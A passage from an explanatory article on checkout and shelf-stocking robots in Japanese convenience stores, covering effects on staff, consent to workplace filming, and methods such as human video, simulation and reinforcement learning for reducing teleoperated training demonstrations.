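Consent is harder to rely on, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. An employer could make refusal easier by offering other work at the same pay and by not recording why someone refused. Explaining what happens to the recordings when someone leaves would also help, because it is hard to remove one person's movements from a model already trained on them.

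A robot at the till would also film customers, who have no employment contract. Most would not stop to read a long notice while buying a rice ball. The drinks robots largely avoid this problem because they work behind the shelves.

### What changes for the shop's own staff

FamilyMart's figure of about 70% less drinks work applies to one job among many. AdverTimes lists others, including serving customers, cleaning, ordering stock and accepting parcels. Master Blaster points out that this makes the overall effect hard to judge.

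A store with two people on duty around the clock uses 48 hours of staff time a day. Telexistence's 2022 estimate of one to three hours saved would be about 2–6% of that, which would rarely let a shop manage with one person fewer.

FamilyMart expects its new tills to cut till work by 20%. That would save more staff time than the robot could at best, if staff spend more than 15 of those 48 hours at the till.

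The people who run each shop decide how to use the saved time. FamilyMart says it should go to customers, and Telexistence also mentions improving the displays. A franchise owner who struggles to pay wages may prefer to shorten a shift. FinWave Japan reports that FamilyMart is also introducing software that draws up shifts automatically. This could make such cuts easier, but it could equally help a shop that can't fill its rota. Neither company has published staff hours from before and after a robot arrived, which would be better evidence of how shops use the saved time than the 70% figure.

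The robot also creates some work. The commenter who claimed to have used one said they had to put a set number of drinks in particular places on the shelf behind it, and called the floor rails a tripping hazard. The new smart shelf should help with the first complaint, because staff can mix products on it. Telexistence hasn't said whether the GHOST still needs the rails. Another commenter welcomed the slow machine and looked forward to taking things a little easier at work.

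Some of the new jobs will be in Japan. Telexistence's November announcement includes vacancies for mechanics to install and maintain the robots in shops, and for people to deal with customers. These jobs may suit someone who no longer wants to work in a fridge, but they require different skills, and the company has not said how many people it will hire.

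## Ways to need fewer human demonstrations

Telexistence expects to record many more demonstrations. It plans to build a "data foundry" in Japan for its government-funded humanoid, a site with many copies of real shop and warehouse settings, according to NEDO. The company wants to collect large-scale data there before the humanoid has any customers, because a robot needs data to get into shops and would otherwise have to be in shops to collect it. It will use the recordings to train a VLA, with a world model alongside.

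Someone has to steer the robot for every hour of teleoperation at such a site, so other developers are looking for cheaper training data. Some film people using their own hands, some replace the physical robot with a virtual one, and some let the robot practise.

### Varied recordings instead of repeated ones

The simplest change is to record more kinds of task in the same time. In NVIDIA's comparison, 500 hours of varied recordings led to 50% task progress and 500 hours of repetitive ones to 33%, with standard errors of 6.3 and 4.2 percentage points. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

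Ye and colleagues think varied demonstrations help the model learn how joint movements change the picture. Wiping the counter or opening a drawer shows the arm in new positions, while picking up a bottle from the same spot for the hundredth time adds little.

Variety makes each hour more useful without reducing the number of hours. Ye and colleagues left open how performance depends on the amount of data, so it is unclear whether 250 varied hours could replace 500 repetitive ones. They thank 23 robot operators by name. If those operators recorded the whole varied dataset, they averaged about 22 hours each, not counting setup time.

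Telexistence could easily get some of the benefit by giving its operators a mixed list of counter jobs instead of a single block task. The operators would still need to repeat some jobs because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, broad training may include too few examples of very precise movements.

### Twelve minutes of people using their own hands

A person can pick up a bottle far more easily by hand than by controlling a robot. To test whether DreamZero could learn from videos of people doing tasks by hand, Ye and colleagues recorded first-person video of nine tasks that were not in the robot's training data. They recorded each task eight times, which gave 72 clips totaling 12 minutes.

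NVIDIA then trained DreamZero for another 10,000 steps on equal parts of the old robot recordings and the new video. For the human clips, the model had to predict only the images, since there were no joint movements to match. Its average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, with standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points.

That gain of 16 points is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be luck. Video of the YAM robot doing the same tasks produced a similar gain, which is somewhat reassuring, but both gains are measured against the same baseline. If the original model happened to do badly in its test, both would look too large. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained for the extra 10,000 steps without the new video, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

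The saving in human time is clearer. The human clips lasted ten seconds on average, compared with about 17 for the same number of clips of the YAM robot. Recording them required no robot or headset, and each task took only 80 seconds of footage. But people still had to demonstrate every task the robot was tested on, and the model relied on its 500 hours of teleoperation data to turn the predicted video into movements.

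### What thousands of hours of human video add

A VLA doesn't predict images, so it can't learn from human video in the same way. Lin and colleagues tried two workarounds in a study that used about 4,000 hours of recordings. Of these, 2,271 hours were first-person video of people from five existing datasets.

One approach was to have an AI model describe the movements in words and train the VLA on the descriptions. Like adding captioned images, this helped in unfamiliar conditions but not on familiar tasks. The descriptions were among the three most useful kinds of extra data in the study.

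The other approach used latent actions. A separate model compares video frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, which stands in for the missing joint movements. Training on these codes helped only when the VLA had little robot data, and the benefit shrank as Lin and colleagues added more. Telexistence's block task has about 90 good recordings, so it might benefit, but the method will probably stop helping if the company's data foundry succeeds.

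Lin and colleagues used 200 demonstrations for each of three long jobs, which gives an idea of how many a new task requires. The jobs were packing a string bag, pouring ingredients into soup and putting away clean dishes. After learning from all the useful kinds of data, their VLA completed an average of 90.2% of the work on a physical two-armed robot. They calculated that this was a 42.9% improvement on a policy trained only on the demonstrations of that job. That policy often failed at precise steps such as fitting a cap onto a bottle.

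One of these jobs takes about 93 seconds, so 200 demonstrations take roughly five hours to record. NVIDIA used 12 hours of recording to teach DreamZero to pack fruit into a bag. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because NVIDIA tested its robot somewhere it hadn't been trained, but they suggest that a new job at the till might need hours of steering rather than weeks.

*DreamDojo* used far more human video, training a world model on 44,000 hours filmed from people's own viewpoints. That is 88 times as much as NVIDIA's varied robot dataset, and one person would need about 21 years of full-time work to record it.

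DreamDojo also relies on latent actions, which gave Lin and colleagues disappointing results, but it uses them for a different task. A VLA has to output exact movements, while DreamDojo takes a movement as input and predicts what will happen. A rough code for "the hand closed and moved left" may be enough for it to learn that a bottle moves with the hand. DreamDojo still needs a small set of recordings from the robot it will represent, because the human footage can't show which joint commands produce the same movement on that robot.

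### Filming staff in a Lawson shop

The Japanese telecoms company KDDI wants to film staff at work in an operating convenience store. Staff at a Lawson in KDDI's headquarters in the Takanawa district of Tokyo will wear lightweight glasses with cameras that record what they look at and how they reach for products, according to Telecompaper's *KDDI wins Japanese govt backing for retail and logistics robot AI*. The filming will cover tasks from handling stock in the back room to filling the shelves. The project is part of the same government programme as Telexistence's.

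NEDO reports that KDDI plans to collect 3,500 hours of data, including this footage. A shop with two people on duty around the clock, both always wearing the glasses, would produce that much in about ten weeks. The staff would be doing their normal work, so recording would add almost no labour, though their consent matters as much as with any workplace filming. KDDI expects this to cost less than teleoperation, which requires equipment and trained operators. The footage would also be varied without anyone inventing tasks.

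The footage is difficult to turn into robot movements. KDDI's software will find the hand's skeleton in each image, track its path, and convert that path into joint movements for a robot with five-fingered hands. It must estimate where the fingers are whenever a carton hides them. It must also separate the hand's movement from that of the camera, which turns with the wearer's head.

Even perfect tracking would recover only where the hand went, and not the joint commands that teleoperation also records.

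The glasses don't record force either. A hand holding a rice ball gently looks much the same as one about to crush it. Other companies in the programme have planned for this. Atom, which is developing a humanoid for factories and warehouses, will use teleoperation to record force and joint positions along with the images. Highlanders, which wants robots to align car parts, argues that sight alone isn't enough for that job.

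The online marketplace Mercari and the warehouse-robot developer Muso Action both plan to collect data with handheld grippers. The person demonstrating needs no robot, and the footage still shows a gripper like the robot's instead of five fingers. At MW, a company that builds houses with robots in them, demonstrators will wear a device that physically prevents movements the robot couldn't copy, so the data won't include any.

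It may be worth changing the robot instead. Ye and colleagues expect that humanoids with dexterous hands could learn more from human video, even though their extra joints make them harder to control. KDDI's choice of five-fingered hands fits this view, but more joints also mean more parts for a shop to maintain.

KDDI plans to test robots in shops in the 2027 financial year, decide in 2028 whether they are commercially viable, and have 1,000 on the market in 2030. The shop trial should be the first good test of whether footage from a store's own staff can train a robot to work there. Outside the government project, KDDI and the AI company Elyza have launched a robotics company that plans to spend 30 billion yen on research and development by the 2030 financial year, according to Telecompaper's *KDDI launches Elyza Robotics with JPY 30 bln investment in physical AI*.

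### Demonstrations without a physical robot

Simulated demonstrations remove the most human steering, because a motion planner can replace the operator. There is also good evidence that they work on a physical robot. In Yin and colleagues' colour-selection test, π0.5 did better after training on 1,500 simulated episodes than on 500 real ones. People still had to build the virtual scenes and objects.

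Simulation might not save time for soft goods. An engineer might spend longer getting a simulated bag of crisps to crumple properly than an operator would spend recording 200 real attempts.

A world model could avoid some of that work, because it learns from video how objects behave. Given a picture of a counter and an instruction such as "put the rice ball in the bag", it generates a clip of the robot doing this. An inverse-dynamics model then estimates the robot's joint movements from the clip. Engineers can train a policy on the clip and the movements as if an operator had recorded them. Ye and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which video generators produced such data for behaviours and places missing from the original recordings.

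The clip may show the wrong events, as DreamZero's predictions sometimes did, and these mistakes would then become training examples. A person or an automated reviewer would have to reject clips in which the robot takes the wrong item or a bottle passes through the side of a bag.

The world model can also replace only the robot, leaving a person in control. The operator moves the controllers, and the model generates what the robot's cameras would show in response. *DreamDojo* can do this at 10.93 images a second and lists live teleoperation among its uses. An operator could practise at a virtual till without breaking anything, and restart each attempt without putting the bottles back.

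Steering a robot in generated video reduces the need for robots and resetting, but each demonstration still takes as long as the person needs to perform it, and the video doesn't record real contact forces. Being able to steer a robot this way is therefore weaker evidence than Yin and colleagues' test, in which a policy trained on simulated data controlled a physical robot.

### Practice with a reward

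In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat the movements that worked. Unlike imitation, this can make a robot better at the task than the people who trained it.

A reward at the end doesn't show which movement deserved it. Engineers therefore often train a value function, V, which estimates the chance of success from what the robot currently sees. They can then judge a movement by how much it changes that chance:

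advantage = V(after the movement) − V(before the movement)

Suppose the robot has a 60% chance of bagging a bottle as it reaches out. If a firm grasp raises the chance to 90%, the advantage is 0.3, and training makes that grasp more likely. If the gripper knocks the bottle and the chance falls to 30%, the advantage is −0.3, and training makes that movement less likely. The robot can learn from both attempts, whereas with imitation, someone would have to remove the bad one.

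Rewards can also encourage speed. If the reward shrinks by 1% every second, success after 10 seconds earns about 90% of the full reward, and success after 40 seconds earns about 67%. This could help a checkout robot become faster than the operators it learned from.

SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank, plans to use reinforcement learning so that its factory robots need fewer human demonstrations. It announced the government-backed project in *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026). The value function, which estimates the robot's chance of success, will also serve as an alarm. When the estimate drops too far, the robot will stop and a remote operator will take over.

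The company presents this as an alternative to collecting huge amounts of data on every unusual situation. NEDO lists the company's targets, which are for the model to complete at least 80% of tasks by itself and the whole system, including remote help, at least 95%, at half a person's speed or better. If the system only just meets both completion targets, operators will rescue 15 tasks in every 100. This approach needs fewer demonstrations but more takeovers, and a shop with thousands of items a day might prefer to pay for the demonstrations.

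The robot also needs some skill before it can practise usefully. A policy that never succeeds gets no rewards, so the version of DreamZero trained on Telexistence's real recordings would have had almost nothing to learn from in the simulator. The version that succeeded 45% of the time would be a much better starting point. Demonstrations are therefore still needed at the start, though perhaps fewer.

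Practice on a physical robot also creates work for people. If each attempt takes 30 seconds and someone needs 15 more to reset the table, 500 attempts take over six hours, including about two hours of resetting. A robot that alternates between picking up a bottle and putting it back could do much of the resetting itself, but someone would still have to stay nearby in case a bottle rolled off the table.

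An automated judge, such as the one AWS wants to use for this, could at least save people from scoring every attempt. But its mistakes would do more damage in training than in a test. A judge that mistakes purple for blue would reward the robot for taking purple blocks, and further training would not correct the error. A team would need to keep checking a sample of the verdicts, especially if the success rate suddenly improved.

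The best published results from commercial sites still come from models that imitate human demonstrations. The measurements Physical Intelligence published from its partners' laundry and order-packing robots came from models fine-tuned on demonstrations, although in February 2026 the company listed π*0.6, a model trained partly by reinforcement learning, among its general-purpose models. Remote staff also step in when something goes wrong with those robots, and at Ultra, the order-packing company, these interventions become data for the next model.

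### How the methods compare

| Method | Human time | Evidence from physical robots | Evidence from shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations | 500 hours, the same as for repeated ones | 50% task progress, compared with 33% | No shop test reported |
| Human video | 12 minutes for nine tasks, after 500 hours of teleoperation | Progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, possibly by luck | KDDI trial planned for the 2027 financial year |
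| Training on many kinds of existing data | About five hours of new recordings per job | 90.2% average completion on three jobs | No shop test reported |
| Simulated demonstrations | No steering if software plans the movements, but people build the scenes | Score of 0.85, compared with 0.73 from a smaller set of real recordings | No shop test reported |
| Reinforcement learning | Demonstrations to start with, then supervision and resetting | Partners' published results used imitation instead | SB Intuitions plans factory trials |
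| Takeover recordings | Little extra, since operators already have to step in | Half as many interventions for a laundry robot | Telexistence collects them in shops but has published no results |

For a checkout robot that handles bottles, simulated demonstrations look like the best way to save steering time, once the virtual robot matches the real one. For soft or fragile goods, Lin and colleagues' approach is better supported by evidence, and it works with the kind of model Telexistence already uses. Human video is promising mainly because it is cheap to collect.

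For a single job, though, needing fewer demonstrations wouldn't save much money. Suppose a job needs five hours of good recordings, half of all recordings fail the screening, and resetting takes as long as recording. An operator would then need about 20 hours, which would cost roughly $160 at Tokyo's minimum wage, or about $30 to $35 at the Manila operators' rate. A few hours on an eight-chip training server would cost as much. Needing fewer demonstrations matters more when the robot has to handle thousands of products, new packaging every season and all the ways customers can put their shopping on a counter.
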